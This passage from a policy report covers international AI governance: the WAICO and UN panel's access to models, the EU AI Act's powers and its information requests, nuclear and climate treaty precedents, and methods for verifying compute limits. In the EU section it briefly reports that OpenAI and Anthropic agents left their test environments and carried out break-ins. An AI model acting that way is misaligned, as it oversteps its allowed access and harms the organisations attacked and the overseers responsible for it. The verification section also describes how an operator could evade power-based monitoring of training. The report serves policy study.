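China also has commercial and strategic motives. The economist Alicia García Herrero, writing in the CEIAS collection, says China wants to make open-weight systems the global default, especially in countries where cost matters more than small gains in benchmark scores. She adds that companies offering free models may not make enough profit to survive. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals.

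The two readings are compatible. A country can gain trained engineers from WAICO and also become more dependent on Chinese technology, and its government may consider that a fair exchange. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network, so membership does not require choosing a side. The Council's rules on voting and money will be better evidence than the speeches. If China pays for almost everything, chooses the head of the Secretariat and supplies most of the drafts for technical standards, the critics will have been right. If Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa can win an argument against China, for instance over publishing a poor safety result for a Chinese model, the organisation will have meaningfully widened participation.

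### Whether either body could get a model to test

Both bodies could download an open-weight model without needing permission, but they would need skilled testers and enough computing power to test it. The UN panel could get these by commissioning a university or one of the national testing bodies. However, the panel is supposed to synthesise existing research, so it could summarise tests that others had run, but running new ones would stretch its mandate.

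The panel would need the developer's permission to access a closed American model. Developers give CAISI and UK AISI access voluntarily, and no UN resolution obliges them to give the panel the same access. A company might agree if it wanted international approval for a model, but it would have to trust people from many rival countries with a version that has no safeguards.

Washington could also forbid such access with another order like the one against Anthropic in June, which barred foreign nationals from using two models. The UN panel could not get around such an order by sending its members to a secure room in California, because all but two of the 40 people on Guterres's list came from outside the United States. WAICO is in a worse position because its members include Russia, Iran and Cuba. American sanctions make it hard to imagine any developer handing a frontier model to an organisation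 that those countries help to govern.

WAICO might have a better chance of testing unreleased Chinese models. Its headquarters will be in the same city as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which already tests for frontier risks, and the Chinese government has far more influence over Chinese developers than the UN has over any country's developers. China's proposed export controls could make it difficult to send a model abroad, but foreign testers could travel to Shanghai and use it there. This access would depend on Beijing, which has not offered it.

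The work of national testers is therefore the most realistic source for both. The UN panel could ask CAISI, UK AISI and Chinese institutes for their unclassified results, compare their methods and point out where they disagree. This review would help governments that have no testers of their own, but it would have the same gaps as the national results. For example, CAISI now publishes mostly on Chinese models, and UK AISI sometimes withholds a model's name.

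The UN panel and most of WAICO's members may lose the access to models that they have today. Asia Society reports that leaders of Chinese AI companies say the government has not pressed them to close their models, but suspects that their consensus in favour of open weights is less durable than they believe. If the strongest Chinese models also became closed, the panel and these members would need permission from a company or government to test any model near the frontier.

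## The European Union's power over models made elsewhere

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose a large fine on a developer that refuses to show it a model, whereas refusing UK AISI or the UN panel carries no penalty. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It can also order a company to take a model off the European market. Few frontier models are European, so these powers mainly affect foreign companies.

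### Why the law reaches foreign developers

Under *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The EU thus sets conditions for doing business in 27 countries with about 450 million people, much as it does for cars and medicines. A foreign developer can avoid these conditions by staying out of the market, but it gives up those customers.

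Foreign developers of the most powerful models must also appoint an authorised representative, an organisation in the EU that agrees in writing to carry out the developer's duties under the Act. This gives officials a contact within their own jurisdiction. The law firm White & Case, in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024), considers the Act's reach much broader than that of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The GDPR applies to foreign companies mainly when they offer services to people in the EU or monitor them. According to another law firm, Freshfields, the AI Act can cover a system run entirely abroad if its output is used in the EU.

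### Duties for the most powerful models

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm to health, security or society. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 of these a second, so 10,000 such chips running at 40% of full speed would pass the threshold in about 29 days.

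A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, which can issue alerts by simple majority.

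This flexibility partly answers the Trump administration's objection to fixed rules. The flexibility matters because a count of training operations leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers, which also affects what the model can do.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives developers of these models four main duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.
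- They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay".
- They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from cyberattack.

The risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This range is much wider than that of the American order of June 2026, but Article 55 sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

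### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into procedures. Companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists. Those that do not sign have to convince the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes its own safety framework, defines its own risk levels and explains which it considers acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The developer still sets the threshold for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now challenge its choice. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

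The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. By the summer of 2026 most of the relevant providers had signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which does not name them. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act itself, including those that release open-weight models that present a systemic risk.

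### From a question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks in which it asks a developer to explain or improve its practices. If these are not enough, the Commission can go further:

1. It can demand information and documents, and fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers did.
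3. It can ask the company to comply with particular duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these requests, but ignoring one can lead to a fine. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks, the Commission can make that promise binding.
4. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs a risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the company has broken the law.
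5. It can impose a fine, after sending the company its preliminary findings and allowing at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

On paper, the second step gives the Commission better access than UK AISI gets through goodwill. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so officials would have to notice a dangerous one and act quickly to stop its release.

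The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with $50 billion in turnover that year, the limit would be $1.5 billion. Using the previous year's figure helps companies that are growing fast. If a company's turnover grew from $10 billion to $50 billion in a year, its limit would be based on the $10 billion and come to $300 million.

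Even $1.5 billion is only about 11 days of that company's sales. Losing the European market could cost more. If the EU accounted for a fifth of its sales, the company would lose $1.5 billion in about eight weeks. But the Commission might hesitate to shut the model out of the market, because European businesses would lose access to it.

### The agents that left their test environments

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The questions were mostly about safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

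OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because their agents had carried out break-ins over the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

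Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The investigations had not opened as of 6 December. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

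The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the incidents at all. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to two provisions that exclude research and development on models before they reach the market. One leaves such models out of the definition of a general-purpose model, and the other puts the research outside the law's scope. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over a test inside a laboratory, even if it goes badly wrong.

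The Commission's best reply is in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". That word would have little effect if the duty began only after development ended. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that an exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. That helps the Commission where a company uses a model internally, but the company could argue that testing a model is different from using it.

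Much may depend on whether the model being tested was already on sale in Europe. If it was, the exclusion for models "before they are placed on the market" should not apply. If it was a prototype, the Commission would have to rely on the broader argument about development. Timing could also be disputed, because when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July, the duties had applied since August 2025 but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

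Virkkunen thinks the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the courts disagree, the EU's law will cover a chatbot sold to the public but not a more capable model that its developer is testing internally. Lawmakers could amend the law to cover such models, but that would take time.

### Staff, amendments and American pressure

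The AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than twice as many technical staff as that unit. Over 30 companies are answering questionnaires, so the safety unit has little more than one person per company.

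Outside experts can help the AI Office. The Scientific Panel includes Yoshua Bengio and several specialists in testing models, and on 9 October it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos. But an investigation still needs permanent staff who can examine a developer's systems, defend the findings in court and keep up with new releases. The AI Office probably has enough people to investigate a few serious cases, but not to examine every frontier model closely.

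The EU amended the Act in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's powers began. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. These problems mostly concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The amendments relaxed a duty to train staff about AI, but also addressed AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over frontier models.

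Washington has been pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules (Euronews, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States. A billion-dollar fine on an American AI company would probably provoke a stronger response.

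So far, the pressure has not kept the Commission from questioning American developers, but fining one or restricting a model would be harder. Washington could also use export law, which it used against Anthropic in June, to stop a company from handing its weights to the Commission. The company would then have to break American or European rules, or leave the European market.

### Whether European rules spread

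The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Companies may follow the rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs more, or other governments may copy them. In response to the GDPR, some companies extended its privacy rights to customers outside Europe, and Brazil passed a similar law.

Safety testing suits the first route well. If a developer tests a model for biological risks to satisfy the AI Office, it does not need to repeat the test for Canada, and better protection against theft of the weights benefits everyone. Release is different, because a company can block European users or exclude them in a licence. Several have launched late in the EU or stayed out:

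| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, in 180 countries | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023, in the US and Britain | May 2024 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU-based developers |

These cases show that the threat to withhold a product is real, but they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to safety rules. All of them came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Privacy law was one reason for Bard's delay, and Meta complained about unpredictable European regulation. Three of the four products arrived within a year, which suggests that most companies find the market too valuable to give up for long.

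A delay can also leave Europe less safe. If a model that is good at cyberattacks is available everywhere except the EU, attackers abroad can use it against European companies while those companies' defenders wait for access. The Commission would have to weigh that risk before keeping a model off the market.

Evidence that other governments are copying the EU's rules for frontier models is mixed. Laws that took effect in California and South Korea in January 2026 place duties on developers of very large models. Both laws use a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. President Biden had already used that number in an executive order in October 2023, before the EU agreed on the final text of its Act, so California and South Korea may have taken the idea of a computing threshold from Washington.

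Other governments could learn from what developers tell the AI Office, but the Act requires the Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Kenya or Brazil might benefit from a safeguard that the EU had demanded, even if their officials never saw the test that led to it.

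## Nuclear and climate precedents

Most of the arrangements for overseeing frontier AI are less than four years old, so it is too early to tell which kind will last. Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1946 and over the climate since the late 1980s. In both fields, the largest powers often reached an agreement before a wider group of countries did, though smaller states or scientists had usually raised the subject first.

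### The Baruch Plan and the atomic agency

The United States made the first attempt at international control of nuclear technology in June 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. Under its proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own and control the world's nuclear resources. The United States would give up its weapons only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

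*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. China would probably see a freeze on AI capabilities at today's levels as a similar attempt to cement American dominance.

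In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower made a smaller proposal, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would hand over fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, to an international agency until neither had enough for a knockout blow. According to the IAEA's timeline, eight Western-aligned governments began drafting the agency's statute in Washington in 1955. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them early the next year. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that a conference of 82 states then supported the text, and 70 signed it on 26 October 1956.

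Fischer's *Looking back* says that when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it was likely to be carried out soon. But the agency also promised help with nuclear power. *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, says the IAEA needed to both promote nuclear technology and deter its military use to win and keep international support.

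### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours. The Soviet embassy relied on a telegraph company's messenger, according to Lawfare. Proposals for a direct link had failed since 1958. The United States proposed one again two months after the crisis, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. Miller (2020) calls the hotline deal the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries in *Nuclear Hotlines*.

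The hotline was a pair of teletype machines, not a telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. The hotline let the leaders explain themselves quickly. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, they exchanged twenty messages, and the Americans used the line to prevent misunderstandings about their fleet's movements, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*.

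The hotline between Washington and Moscow didn't limit any weapon or give either side a way to check what the other told it. Neither side used it in the tense weeks before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when it might have helped most. It could also make a crisis worse. During that war, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin used it to warn of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe", and President Lyndon Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure".

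In its 1962 proposal, the United States argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list every situation in which the hotline might be used. This was workable because the line connected heads of government, who would recognise a military crisis. Only in 1971 did a separate agreement on accidents list some of the events that called for a message, such as missile launches that the other side might misread. The US–China incident channel is supposed to handle technical events that a president may never have heard of, so it will probably need a list much sooner.

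A crisis line for AI will also need both governments to answer it. Washington and Beijing have negotiated several crisis lines, but War on the Rocks reports that Beijing rarely uses them in real crises. Lawfare suggests either a new line for civilian and military AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. The second option would be quicker to set up, but it would rely on lines that Beijing tends not to answer.

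When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, the White House called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped broader measures would follow (Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*). One followed within seven weeks. The two countries and Britain had been trying to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. A former American official told the Nuclear Museum that the United States had started by demanding twenty inspections a year at Soviet sites, and that he and his colleagues concluded they needed at least seven. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

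The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned only the nuclear tests they could already detect from outside one another's territory, which were those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, and the arms race continued with them. The three governments then opened the treaty to all other countries. More than a hundred signed, though France and China refused.

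### How others changed the superpowers' treaty

Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, took the lead on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It brought the idea to the United Nations in 1959, and the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted rival drafts in 1965. They disagreed mainly over a proposed NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. A majority in the General Assembly could not have settled this dispute. The United States dropped the force, and the two governments began private talks in autumn 1966. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee they co-chaired.

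That text was far from complete. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), it had no language on inspection and no specific article on nuclear disarmament. By the time the two powers submitted the seventh version on 31 May 1968, other governments had won several changes:

- Mexico pressed for a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a duty on advanced countries to help. It had just led a treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of Latin America, and its diplomats used that as leverage, according to the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*.
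- States without nuclear weapons obtained a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament "in good faith".
- West Germany, Italy and their neighbours obtained a way to keep their own regional inspectors.

Johnson joked that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty as it stands now". The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions, and 62 states signed on the first day. India and Brazil abstained. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and India wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. France and China did not join until 1992.

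The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may have done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build them. Only five have done so since, and one of those gave them up. Scholars dispute how much credit the treaty deserves. The political scientist Etel Solingen thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more.

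### How inspection came to be accepted

The IAEA hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962. The Soviet Union initially opposed inspection under the NPT, then insisted on it for the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, all of which belonged to NATO. Euratom already had its own inspectors and did not want IAEA inspectors as well. The treaty's final text let countries negotiate with the IAEA either individually or as a group, so Euratom could keep its inspection system within the IAEA's.

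Countries without nuclear weapons still objected that they would have to open their power stations to inspectors, while their commercial competitors in the nuclear states would not. On 2 December 1967, the United States offered to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear facilities except those with "direct national security significance", and Britain made a similar offer. The nuclear states were slow to follow through. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the American inspection agreement took effect in 1980 and the Soviet one in 1985, and the IAEA's board approved China's in 1988.

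Governments accepted nuclear inspections in exchange for technology. The terms preserved an existing regional system, and the strongest country had already offered to open its own civilian plants to inspectors. If the American government asked to examine Chinese AI laboratories, it would face the same complaint about unequal treatment unless it also opened American companies' laboratories.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a serious weakness, which a State Department analyst noticed before anyone had signed it. A country could legally get close to building a bomb, leave the treaty and finish the work. Inspectors gained the authority to visit suspect sites at short notice only in the 1990s, through an additional agreement that binds only the countries that accept it.

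### From Copenhagen to Paris

Climate diplomacy began with scientists. Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and its first report, in 1990, helped prepare a UN convention that governments adopted in 1992. Nearly every country joined the convention, which gave negotiators annual conferences and a permanent secretariat. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has no comparable treaty to inform, because it reports to a dialogue that cannot adopt rules.

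The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for richer countries only. The United States never ratified it, largely because China and other developing countries had no targets. China then overtook the United States as the largest emitter, and neither country was bound by a target.

In the final hours of the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short text among themselves. Governments would submit their own pledges, try to keep warming below 2°C, and raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020. UN climate conferences work by consensus, and several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, objected to the content or to having been left out, so the conference only "took note" of the text. But over a hundred countries later associated themselves with it,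 and the next conference, in Cancún, adopted most of its main points.

In November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced national emissions targets in Beijing. The United States aimed to cut its emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and China aimed for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Neither government could now use the other's inaction as a reason to wait. They also agreed that countries' duties should reflect "different national circumstances", a phrase that loosened the Kyoto Protocol's fixed division between rich and poor countries. Negotiators used it in the Paris Agreement thirteen months later.

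The United States and China produced roughly 40% of the world's emissions and could not cut the rest themselves. More than 180 countries submitted climate plans for the Paris Agreement. Small island states won a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and poorer countries obtained commitments on finance and adaptation. The agreement also set common reporting rules and a review every five years. A bilateral announcement could not have given the island states any commitment to which they could hold the United States or China.

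The United States and China ratified the Paris Agreement together in September 2016, which helped bring it into force within a year of its adoption. The United States has since left twice, most recently in January 2026. The secretariat and reporting rules continued, but the agreement lost the pledges of the second-largest emitter.

### What separated success from failure

Four conditions might explain why some of these efforts succeeded: a recent crisis, something governments could count, a benefit for other states, and a standing secretariat.

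| Effort | Recent crisis | Something to count | Benefit for other states | Secretariat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Hiroshima | nuclear material | peaceful nuclear energy | none yet | rejected |
| IAEA, 1957 | none | nuclear material | help with nuclear power | its own | founded, weak at first |
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuba | nothing | lower risk of war | none | working within a year |
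| Test ban, 1963 | Cuba | explosions | less fallout | none | over 100 signatories |
| NPT, 1968 | China's first test | nuclear material | civilian technology | the IAEA | nearly universal |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | none | emissions | finance | UN climate body | noted only |
| Paris, 2015 | none | emissions | finance, a say in the text | UN climate body | adopted |

None of the four alone separates the successes from the failures. The Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, and Paris succeeded without a sudden disaster. A crisis seems to help most when it frightens both rivals at once, as the Cuban missile crisis did, and the AI break-ins of summer 2026 were far smaller. Copenhagen and Paris had the same secretariat and the same emissions to count, and differed mainly in how the large powers treated other countries. In 2009 other delegations received a finished text on the last night, whereas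 after two countries made pledges in 2014, the rest had over a year to negotiate around them. The NPT's critics likewise had almost ten months between the superpowers' common draft and the UN vote.

The claim that great-power deals come first is therefore about half right. Two or three powers struck the decisive bargains in 1963, 1967 and 2014. But Ireland had already put the spread of nuclear weapons on the agenda, and the NPT and climate bargains relied on institutions that already existed, the IAEA and the UN climate convention. These are also only a few cases, and they influenced one another. As Hatz notes, we cannot rerun history with one condition changed.

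### An atomic agency for AI

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued for an international AI agency in 2021, and the idea spread widely in 2023, when Guterres supported an AI watchdog modelled on the IAEA. The idea is still popular among diplomats. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

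*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends an IAEA-style agency for AI against the objection that governments disagree about the danger, arguing that the AI summits and Bengio's reports will help build agreement. It also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, since most assessments credit it with building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for AI because they combine legal duties with inspection. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more conditional. In Hatz's summary, it argues that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

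*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the knowledge nuclear safeguards rest on has no equivalent for AI capabilities, so a new agency modeled on the IAEA would copy only the institution's form. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)).

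The critics are right about measurement. An IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. AI has no equivalent measure, since the training thresholds in European and Californian law do not directly measure what a model can do. Baker and others focus on computer chips because they can be counted, but inspectors would learn little about an existing model by counting chips.

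Model weights are harder to control than plutonium because they can be copied. Plutonium goes missing when it is stolen, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched. A developer can also publish them. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, acknowledges that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

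Private companies hold AI technology, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs and could make promises about them. Climate is the closer comparison, because the American government owned few of the power stations and factories behind the country's emissions. But it could regulate them. Without a law on testing frontier models, it can promise other states less about AI than it could about emissions.

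The NPT took about three and a half years to go from the first private talks to entry into force, while in 2026 AI models took only seven months to progress from UK AISI's easier test network to its hardest. A treaty on dangerous AI abilities would therefore need a body that could keep revising the list of abilities the treaty covers.

Governments also disagree about which AI risks matter most, although the risk of cyberattack is becoming harder to dismiss. By contrast, the bombing of Hiroshima made the destructive power of nuclear weapons clear without any need for an expert panel.

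Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison, arguing that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Most of the works in the review that consider an IAEA for AI stress its limits, and several favour combining functions from different institutions. Some nuclear precedents apply more directly to military AI. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed nuclear-style safeguards for military AI, building on the 2024 Lima statement about human control of nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

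Climate agreements have a different limit as a precedent. Because emissions add up, a country that cuts its own helps a little even if others do nothing, and an agreement built from voluntary national pledges can still slow the damage. With AI, a single developer can make a dangerous capability available to everyone. If nineteen developers withhold models that can attack power grids but a twentieth publishes the weights of its own, attackers can use that one.

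## How one government could check another's claims

A government that restricted its own developers while other countries did not would give up an advantage and still face the danger from its rivals' models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may for this reason refuse to limit advanced AI unless they can verify each other's compliance. A treaty with 190 members would have the same problem, because it would still depend on the few that have frontier developers.

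### What there is to check

Under an agreement on frontier AI, a government might have to show other governments that:

- a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations
- a developer tested a model for a particular danger and got the results it reported
- the model now in use is the one the developer tested
- officials passed on every serious incident they knew about.

Inspectors can check a declared training run or test by examining what the developer shows them. They also have to look for undeclared work, in both known and hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would choose whichever route was least likely to be detected. Even excellent checks on declared data centres therefore achieve little if a cheat could do the same work in a hidden one.

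### The size of a large training run

Suppose two governments agreed that no training run should exceed 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the EU's threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its full speed performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip would take 1.25 × 10^12 seconds, or about 14.5 million days, to complete a run at the limit. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 chips.

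Ten thousand of these chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW), according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The example run would therefore draw about 145 MW day and night, nearly all of which would turn into heat. A site that size needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, uses much less computation than the original training, but it can strengthen a dangerous skill or remove a model's refusals. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a limit of 10^23 operations for such training. The table compares how long different sites would take to reach each limit.

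| Chips | Power | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 | Time to reach 10^23 | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145,000 | 145 MW | 100 days | 29 minutes | very large plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 years | 7 hours | cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 40 years | 3 days | chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 400 years | 29 days | ordinary air-conditioning units on a shipping container |

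Heavy use of a finished model is hard to recognise for another reason. Serving millions of users can occupy as many chips as training did, but each copy of the model needs few chips, so a company can spread the work over many data centres, where it looks like any other online service. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that one method of classifying what chips are running would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

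### Counting chips and finding data centres

Few companies make advanced chips and their memory, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory, track it to a data centre and investigate if it went missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because nobody could secretly build a factory capable of making frontier chips.

The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. The example run needs 145,000, so counting chips could not rule out such a run.

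Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. In one test, an automated classifier detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but none of the smaller ones. Inspectors could also search electricity records for loads that stay flat day and night, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 MW.

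These methods work less well against a state trying to hide something. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would take four years to complete the example run, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. A site with 100,000 chips would take only about 145 days. A developer could also split the run between smaller sites, which is becoming easier as engineers learn to train models over slower connections.

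### Monitoring power and networks

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are doing, and the electric current the chips draw is one clue. In a November 2026 experiment described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering users, then raised an alarm when the pattern changed. In 188 episodes, an operator tried to hide training by alternating it with permitted work, and the program caught every one, typically within three seconds.

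The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 145,000 chips would raise nearly 400,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. Kimpson also found that an operator can defeat the method by secretly training a model while the program is learning what normal work looks like. The program can then miss later hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. In the experiment, the program distinguished training from other work, which would help enforce a ban on training but not a limit on the size of training runs.

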